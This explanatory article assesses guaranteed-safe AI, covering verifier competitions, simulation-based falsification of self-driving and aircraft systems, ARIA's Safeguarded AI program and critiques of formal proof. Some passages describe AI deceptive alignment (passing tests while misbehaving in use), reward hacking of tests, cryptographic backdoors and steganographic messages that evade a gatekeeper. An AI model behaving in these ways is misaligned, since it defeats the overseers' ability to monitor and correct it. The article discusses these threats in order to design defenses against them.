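These counts can miss false proofs. The organizers do not know most of the answers in advance, so they accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported all 200 vision transformer queries as proved, while no other tool proved more than 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Its results may have been correct, but the organizers had no way to check. They hope to eventually require certificates for proofs.

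A correct proof may also fail to cover the software that runs the network. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round at every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests verifiers on networks written as C code, where they must account for rounding, but its largest network has only 170,000 parameters.

### How far this is from a frontier language model

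The networks in VNN-COMP 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had 175 billion in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as the largest network in the competition.

But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, though some of them allowed changes to only a few pixels. It settled 62 percent of the queries about the vision transformers, which have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Current language models are also based on transformers.

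Text is a further problem because it lacks the simple region of similar inputs that surrounds an image. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that sequences of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, have no comparable region. Checking every possible prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that only observes a model's outputs may have to try every prompt in the worst case. To avoid this, the verifier needs a more structured set of prompts that it can analyze without listing them all.

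The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP avoid this problem by leaving the language model out of the verification. A language model turns a sentence and many reworded versions of it into lists of numbers. The verifier then draws a box around those lists and checks whether a small network of about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the same label. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Any proof covers only the small network, not the whole system.

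## How can guaranteed-safe AI components be used for testing?

Neural network verifiers check one network at a time, but most safety rules are about the effects of a network's output. For example, whether a steering command is dangerous depends on the road and the other cars. In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model predicts the effects of each output, so the safety specification can refer to them.

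GS AI's three components can also be used as a testing system. The world model acts as a simulator, the specification is the test oracle, and the verifier searches for behavior that breaks the specification. Researchers were testing self-driving cars and aircraft software this way before the GS AI proposal.

### The levels of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if developers managed to build it:

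| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties |
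| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal rules that use neural networks to recognize some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the rules must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

A project can mix levels, with a very strict model of its sensors and a looser one of human behavior. Verifiers have a longer scale:

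| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to templates filled in at random |
| 4–5 | Fuzzing, first from outputs alone and then also from internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 8 | A search that also shows how much it has left to cover |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
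| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Levels 1 to 7 all consist of testing or searching for counterexamples. AFL works much like level 5, because it uses what happens inside a program to choose its next inputs. Level 7 can include gradient attacks such as PGD, as long as the search would eventually reach every input. Level 8 is still a search, but when it stops, the user knows how much remains unchecked.

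Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. To show what testing can miss, they point out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of release. But they want research to continue at every level, because nobody knows how soon the most dangerous AI systems will arrive.

### Turning a rule into a score

Falsification means searching for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists. For cars and aircraft, engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". One such rule is that a car always stays at least 5 meters from an obstacle.

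A pass or fail verdict does little to guide a search for violations, so a program called a monitor gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For a rule that requires a distance of at least 5 meters, the score is the closest distance during the run minus 5. A run with a closest distance of 7 meters scores +2, and one with a closest distance of 4 meters scores −1. An optimizer then changes the conditions of the run to lower the score.

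Suppose the car is moving at 10 meters per second and the obstacle is 27 meters away. After a short reaction time, the car brakes at 5 meters per second squared, which takes another 10 meters:

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Closest approach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 7 m | +2 |
| 1.1 s | 11 m | 6 m | +1 |
| 1.2 s | 12 m | 5 m | 0 |
| 1.3 s | 13 m | 4 m | −1 |

The first three runs all pass, but the optimizer can use their scores to detect that a longer reaction time brings the car closer to a violation. AFL gets similar guidance when a program checks for "bad!" one letter at a time.

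This example is simple enough to solve by hand. A realistic simulation might include a camera, a neural network and several other cars, but the optimizer still only needs to run it and read the score.

Longer rules combine scores. "Always" takes the lowest value during the run, and "eventually" takes the highest. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the lower of their two scores, so when one is in meters and the other in meters per second, the choice of units may determine which condition the optimizer works on. The optimizer can also get stuck at a low positive score while a real failure lies elsewhere.

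### Orange cars and near-collisions

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit for this kind of search. The user supplies the system under test, a specification and a model of the environment, usually written in a language called Scenic. A Scenic program describes many possible scenes. One might put a car at a random point in a lane and another 5 to 8 meters behind it. VerifAI picks specific scenes, runs them in a simulator and can use the scores to choose more. It treats the simulator as a black box, so this search is roughly a level 4 verifier.

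VerifAI varies features such as the positions and colors of cars, whereas the checks on image classifiers varied individual pixels. Its specification covers the whole system, not just the neural network. Seshia and colleagues had recommended specifying the whole system because it is hard to specify formally how a network should tell people from other objects, but easy to write a rule about keeping a minimum distance.

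In one test, a simulated self-driving car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the self-driving car was supposed to start changing lanes when they were less than 15 meters away. VerifAI could vary the objects' positions and orientations, the broken-down car's color, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

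An engineer might never think to try an orange car, but the cause is easy to understand once the search has found it. Dreossi and colleagues did not report a comparison with random sampling on the same problem, so it's unclear how much the scores helped.

They also re-created in simulation an accident from March 2017 in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turned left and hit a self-driving car. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the two cars from each other. By varying the two cars' starting positions, the researchers could work out how early a "smart" intersection would have to warn the self-driving car for it to avoid the crash reliably, which helped set a design requirement.

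In a third test, a neural network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. It failed in 38 of 1,000 runs with different poles and starting positions. As with fuzzing, this failure rate is not an estimate of how often the network would fail in ordinary use.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the most likely failures of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. A run counts as a failure if two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

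The simulator contains models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, all with random elements. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search controls these elements indirectly, by choosing the seeds, the numbers that determine what the simulator's random number generators produce. The reward adds up the logarithms of each step's probability, so among runs that end in a near-collision, the most likely one earns the most.

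For example, a near-collision might require three events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their combined probability is 0.025, and their logarithms add up to about −3.7. Another near-collision might require a single event with a probability of 0.01, for a total of about −4.6. The search therefore favors the first, even though it requires more events.

The researchers were part of the ACAS X validation team and tested prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration in encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. The comparison is useful because some encounters may be so difficult that any system would fail. The team reported its results to the developers, who were still working on the design. By 2018, ACAS X had become the next international standard.

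### Deciding what a failure means

Suppose a simulated car comes within 4 meters of an obstacle. The engineers must decide which part of the setup to change:

- If the controller braked too late, they repair or retrain it.
- If the car was passing a parked van at walking pace, the rule may be too strict, so they could allow smaller distances at low speeds.
- If the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones, they correct the world model.

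They then run the search again, and the next failure may require a different kind of change. VerifAI stores failures in a table with a column for each feature, so an engineer can see that many involve, say, an orange car. Developers can also add failing scenes to a network's training data. In one such scene, the network had detected only one car when there were two.

Relaxing the rule or adjusting the simulator is often easier than repairing the controller, but either change can make the failure disappear without making the car any safer. Infineon's engineers faced a similar risk with the constraints they added by hand. A change to the simulated brakes should therefore be based on measurements of real brakes.

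Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with the specification by generating cases on which two proposed specifications disagree. A person may find it easier to decide whether passing a van at 4 meters is acceptable than to choose between two formulas in temporal logic.

### When the world model is wrong

A faulty world model can produce spurious failures. An optimizer makes this worse because it searches for low scores, whatever their cause. If simulated pedestrians can jump five meters sideways, the search may keep returning impossible collisions. Engineers can filter these out by checking whether each step could really happen, or by replaying the run on a test track if that is safe.

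GS AI's requirements for proof can add to the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, where feasible, to allow more than can really happen. They suggest modeling people as a set of possible behaviors, all of which the verifier must check. A tester using that model may get many failures that depend on extremely unlikely behavior. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by using probabilities. The best world model for a proof may therefore not be the best one for testing.

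Failures missing from the world model are harder to deal with, because there is nothing to replay. A world model may leave out one of the system's modes, which are situations where different rules apply, such as when a car drives onto ice or hits a wall. No search inside that model can then find the failures that depend on the missing mode.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, measured how this happens when a language model writes the world model as a program. The language model gets some sample runs, and its program passes if it reproduces them. In one of the test systems, a cart can move left to a small reward or right toward a larger one that is blocked by a wall. The sample runs use random actions, so most never reach the wall.

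With the wall at its farthest position, a random run hits it with probability 0.0024. The probability that 40 independent runs all miss it is 0.9976^40, or about 91 percent. A 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once would require about 1,250 runs.

Whenever the samples contained no contact with the wall, the resulting program left the wall out and still passed. A planner using such a program drove the cart toward the larger reward and got stuck at the wall in every run. A planner with the correct model would have gone left. In a more complicated system with two hidden regions, random actions did better than the misled planner in all 100 comparisons.

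The acceptance test failed to prevent this because the planner pursued a goal, unlike the sample runs. Only about 2 percent of the planner's queries on the cart were in areas where the test provably gave useful information about the model. Adding a separate test with 40 random runs would help only a little, since there would still be about an 83 percent chance that all 80 runs would miss the farthest wall.

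Models sometimes failed even when their samples showed the mode. When the samples included contact with a simple barrier, GPT-5 models wrote exactly the right rule in 105 of 111 attempts, but for regions in a two-dimensional plane, none of 156 attempts succeeded. In one experiment, the language model never recovered the region, even though the data was sufficient for a three-line calculation to recover it from every sample. Four of the GPT-5 programs had the opposite fault and included a nonexistent barrier that their samples could not rule out.

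These experiments were about planning, but the same problem affects testing. A search for crashes in a model without the wall would never find the cart hitting it, however long it ran. A barrier that exists only in the model could produce crashes that wouldn't happen in reality. Developers would probably do better to compare the world model with reality in the places that a planner or a search visits, although this may be expensive or dangerous.

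Errors in the world model also weaken proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps in the model, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1 percent and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 percent. For an unfamiliar environment, nobody may know ε.

They therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if events contradict the world model. A self-driving car cannot simply shut down in traffic, so the backup has to bring it to a safe state. In the cart example, however, the first sign that the model is wrong would be the collision.

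### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI, under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as power grids. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

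The program's first director, David Dalrymple, has since canceled an £18 million machine-learning track because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The money went to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann, who took over as director, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and moved the program's main focus to cybersecurity.

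Much of the work so far has gone into foundations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research groups developing a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Several of these projects had closed by September 2026. In an applied project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains. By October 2026, Ammann's program was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

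ARIA has planned for testing from early on, though the uses described here are design goals rather than results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a call for tools to help people review sample runs, either as a quick check or for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Under the updated plan, the platform would store counterexamples that refute a proposed certificate, so AI agents can use them in their next attempt. It would also show people edge cases and counterexamples when they check a specification.

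The cybersecurity projects make more direct use of testing. Ammann's program plans eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building software and proving its security properties, then an independent red team attacks the software for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results. The red team can see all the builders' work and must supply reproducible evidence of any successful attack. ARIA set aside £2–3 million for the red team, nearly as much as for each team of builders.

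ARIA pays for these attacks because a proof can hold even if its specification, list of threats or assumptions are wrong. The red team attacks the software itself, so it can find failures that the builders' models leave out.

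## Would guaranteed-safe AI pay off mainly as search?

In ARIA's cybersecurity projects, builders prove properties of software that a red team then attacks, so the results may show whether search or proof prevents more failures. For this comparison, GS AI counts as useful mainly for search if developers prevent most failures by finding counterexamples and repairing the system before release, and as useful for its proofs if people act on them.

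A gatekeeper's value comes from proof rather than search. It refuses any action that the verifier cannot prove safe, so it can prevent an accident even when nobody has found or fixed a bug.

### Does the analogy with software hold?

In software, search worked best when failures were easy to replay, the test oracle was clear, developers could repair failures one at a time, and the remaining failures were tolerable. These conditions hold to very different degrees for a power grid controller, an agent that writes code, and a general AI that acts in the open world.

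Replay is easiest for the coding agent, because its output is a program that a tester can run on a suspicious input without a world model. Testers can replay a grid controller's failure in a simulator, but they will not cause a real blackout to confirm it. A general AI's failure might be a plan that takes months and depends on how people react. Even the plan's first step may be hard to reproduce, because modern AI agents are nondeterministic, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) points out.

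A power grid's voltage and frequency limits can serve as an oracle. Generated code can be checked with crash detectors and sometimes against an older program. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples of GS AI is translating a program from C to Rust, where the new version must behave like the old one and avoid some kinds of security hole. Their example of a household robot is much harder because its specification requires that no harm comes to humans. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful would avoid some of this difficulty, but checking it would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

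Repair is harder for all three than for ordinary software. A programmer can fix a bug in generated code, but the agent may write the same bug again. Developers can retrain a small grid controller and repeat the whole search to see whether they have broken anything else, but they can't search everything a general AI might do.

How many failures people can tolerate depends on where they use the system. They can tolerate more in generated code that might run a photo app than in code that might run a water plant. A grid operator can tolerate some mistakes by the AI if a backup controller corrects them in time. Dalrymple and colleagues worry mainly about AI that could permanently disempower humanity, which nobody could repair.

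The analogy holds well for most generated code, fairly well for a controller with a good simulator, and least well for a general AI. Even for a general AI, proof is not a better choice, because it needs the same missing specification and usually a more complete world model than search does.

### Why search might provide most of the benefit

A search can be useful before its world model is finished. VerifAI's simulated road did not have to be fully accurate to expose the problem with the orange car. Seshia and colleagues made the general point in 2017 that formal engines had produced valuable tests for circuits and software without proving them correct.

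Counterexamples also remain useful after a controller is replaced, because developers could test the new one on the situations where the old one failed. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse specifications and verification methods for new AI systems in a similar way, which would spread the cost.

But methods that take less work might find the same failures. Fuzzers overtook symbolic execution at finding bugs, and a simple gradient attack found 93 percent as many counterexamples as the best neural network verifier. Human red teams and language models could similarly match or overtake GS AI at finding failures. In the coding agent's case, they can attack the program directly, so a formal world model adds little to the search.

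Any large search for bugs in the grid controller needs a simulator, whether a verifier or a language model runs the search. The world model and specification may therefore remain useful for testing even if the verifier does not. However, an ordinary simulator would often be enough for testing, and it takes less work to build than a model strict enough to support a proof.

### Why the framework's authors want guarantees

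*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Several of them know the value of search. Clark Barrett helped create Reluplex, and Seshia had written about using formal engines to generate tests. The paper still argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous AI system.

One reason is that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. In an extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a secret input triggers, and use cryptography to make it practically impossible to find. A solver found x = 10 in the function `f` because the code revealed the condition for failure, but here the code would not reveal the trigger. The solver also could not easily prove that the backdoor was absent, which is a reason for GS AI to check the system's outputs instead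 of its internal workings.

Another reason is that conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate may stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. The evidence is weak even if nothing changes, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without one. By the 3/n rule, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about three per million miles.

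A capable AI could create a similar gap deliberately, by behaving well in tests and badly in real use, if it can tell the two apart. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this possibility as deceptive alignment. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would show only how the system behaves when it recognizes a test. A proof that covers every input would not have this weakness, nor would a gatekeeper that checks every action during real use.

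Training on the failures that a search finds can also make the search less informative. Suppose a system has 100 faults and a simulator can expose 80 of them. After retraining, the search might find none, while the other 20 remain. The system might also have learned to satisfy the simulator's definition of safety in an unintended way. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Goodhart's law and warn that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system is optimized against it. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping a separate search whose results they never use for training.

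Dalrymple gave a related argument for proof in the interview that explained ARIA's change of plan. An AI that learns to write code by passing tests can exploit gaps in the tests, but a proof checker requires the code to be correct in all cases. This makes cheating much harder, though the AI can still exploit a gap in the specification, as happened with the program that always returned 0 for the ladder problem.

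### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unlikely in the near term. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that certain internal bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but had not proved that it would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions had failed, and software accounted for about 20 percent of the failure risk. Removing every software failure would therefore have reduced the failure rate from roughly 50 percent to 40 percent.

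Dickson thinks AI may help with proofs but sees much less evidence that it will solve modeling and specification problems. AI's later progress is consistent with this, since the proofs of xv6 and the Riemann hypothesis both relied on specifications that people had examined carefully. Dickson expects formal verification to keep producing the kinds of results it already does, such as more reliable code and safer cars, but does not predict that GS AI will succeed as search, and recommends looking elsewhere for protection against the worst threats.

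The sharpest disagreement is over machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating entire human bodies for years, whereas researchers in 2022 could simulate only one very simple cell for 20 minutes. One reader objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had claimed only that a machine could be proven not to make certain pathogens, which is a much weaker claim than the one Dickson attacked.

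*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests a specification between these two. A verifier could reject a virus's sequence if any of its proteins might help the virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but Ammann accepts such false alarms because a model can support a safety guarantee without being exact, as long as it never underestimates the danger. The rule would still miss sequences that cause harm without infection, such as a gene for a toxin. In a comment on the article, Omohundro proposes an even simpler rule, in which experts approve a list of sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else.

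Each of these specifications is easier to verify than Dickson's, but each also leaves more of the safety question to people. With Omohundro's list, the proof covers only whether the machine follows the list, and the experts have to judge whether the approved sequences are safe.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, doubts that even the intermediate kind of model is feasible. A model in which anything can happen is never wrong, but it is useless because no action is provably safe in it. Hatfield-Dodds does not believe anyone can build a model of a complicated physical system that is both sound and precise enough to be useful. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the GS AI paper was less than a year old and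 nobody had promised large demonstrations so soon.

Because ARIA has moved to cybersecurity, its first big demonstrations will not settle this dispute. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supported using AI to build verified software, but said that this was no substitute for working on AI safety.

Ammann also concedes that GS AI suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, and largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the parameters of a large model.

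### Proof at the interfaces, search elsewhere

If people cannot verify a powerful AI or its surroundings, they may still be able to verify the narrow points where it affects the world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention several partial successes that could be useful even if their larger plans fail, including secure logins and remote shutdown switches. All of these depend on proving something, so their fallback is to prove narrower properties rather than to search for bugs.

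*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), by the writer of a newsletter about GS AI, goes further and calls verifying the AI model itself a nonstarter. It cites an attempt to find short proofs about small transformers, in which the computation needed to check a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much computation. The article recommends using proofs to harden software such as SSH, which people use to control computers remotely, and to check code before an AI may run it. Proof would then be one of several layers of defense.

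The tool PC³ works at this kind of interface. It prompts a language model to write a program together with a proof that every dangerous function call is safe, as *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes. Suppose the program may open only files in a folder called "reports", and an attacker supplies the name "../passwords", where the two dots mean "go up one folder". A fuzzer would try many such names, while PC³ requires a proof that no name can open a file outside the folder. PC³ automatically generates the conditions to be proved, so the user does not have to write them in formal logic.

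Ammann describes a similar arrangement for physical systems, called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced AI controller runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could still make it safe. Suppose a tank must stay below 50 degrees and may warm by up to 4 degrees after the backup takes over. The verifier then only has to show that the next action will leave the tank below 46. If the tank is at 44 and the action could add between 1 and 3 degrees, the result might be 47, so the backup takes over, even though the action would probably have been harmless. In testing, a spurious counterexample like this wastes an engineer's time, but here it prevents the AI from doing useful work.

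A gatekeeper also has to consider what the AI could communicate through its choice of solution. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally safe, an AI could send a hidden ten-bit message by choosing one of them, and testing each schedule would reveal nothing wrong. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI could only give the answer or withhold it. Where this is too strict, the gatekeeper could limit how many solutions the AI can choose from.

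In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that a neural network write a verified program and that people then use the program instead of the network where possible. This replaces the hard problem of checking a general AI with the easier one of checking generated code, where both search and proof work well, but only for tasks that an ordinary program can do. Tegmark's team is trying this on the messaging app Signal.

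Other work from 2025 and 2026 also focuses on narrow targets. ARIA considered a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid or water system. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says that proofs can eliminate whole classes of vulnerability but not all risk.

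Some evidence suggests that such proofs hold up against determined attackers. Ammann's 2026 plan for the ARIA program cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA project that put formally verified software, including the seL4 kernel, on real vehicles. The verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks, including on a manned helicopter.

Two recent theorems limit what any gatekeeper can do, but they leave room for this approach. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) shows that, under strict definitions, an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and always at least as capable as people. In a classic kind of puzzle that shows how such limits arise, a program submits itself to a gatekeeper for a safety check. It does something harmful if the answer is "safe" and stops otherwise. Either "safe" or "unsafe" would be a false answer, so an accurate gatekeeper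 must give neither. A person who trusts the gatekeeper can work out that it will not answer "safe", and conclude that the program is safe.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is also about approving *every* safe program. A practical gatekeeper can refuse some safe programs, just as a sound verifier can raise false alarms. These refusals would lose some usefulness, and nobody yet knows how much for a very capable AI.

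### What would tell these outcomes apart?

The most useful experiment would give several teams the same budget to find failures in one system, such as a grid controller. One team would build a formal world model and use a verifier. A second would get the same world model but search it with gradient attacks and language models. A third would use whatever methods it liked, without the model. The time spent writing the model and the specification would count against the first team's budget, and the same amount would be deducted from the second team's. Only failures the researchers could confirm outside the model would count.

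Suppose the verifier team found 40 real failures and the other two teams together found 70, with 30 in common. The verifier team would have found ten that the others missed. The researchers could then double the other teams' budgets. If those teams then found nine of the ten, the verifier would mostly have saved time. If they found none, the verifier would probably be reaching failures that the other methods miss. Comparing the first team with the second would show the value of the verifier, and comparing the second with the third would show the value of the world model.

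Other evidence could come from ordinary use:

| Observation | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Formal tools keep finding serious failures that cheaper methods miss at equal cost | GS AI mainly as search |
| Cheaper methods find nearly all the same failures | Little use for GS AI as search, so its value would depend on proof |
| Operators or regulators accept proofs in place of tests, and few failures later occur in the proved parts | GS AI mainly as proof |
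| Red teams break the code and assumptions around verified interfaces, but not the interfaces | Proof for interfaces and search for the rest |

ARIA's red team could supply evidence for the last two rows if it recorded whether each successful attack broke a proved property, a specification or an assumption. Fonseca and colleagues sorted bugs in verified distributed systems similarly.

Developers should also compare how often an AI breaks the same rule in tests and in monitored use. If the rate is much higher in use, the tests are missing something, perhaps because the AI recognizes them. A search that relies on those tests would then look more successful than it is.
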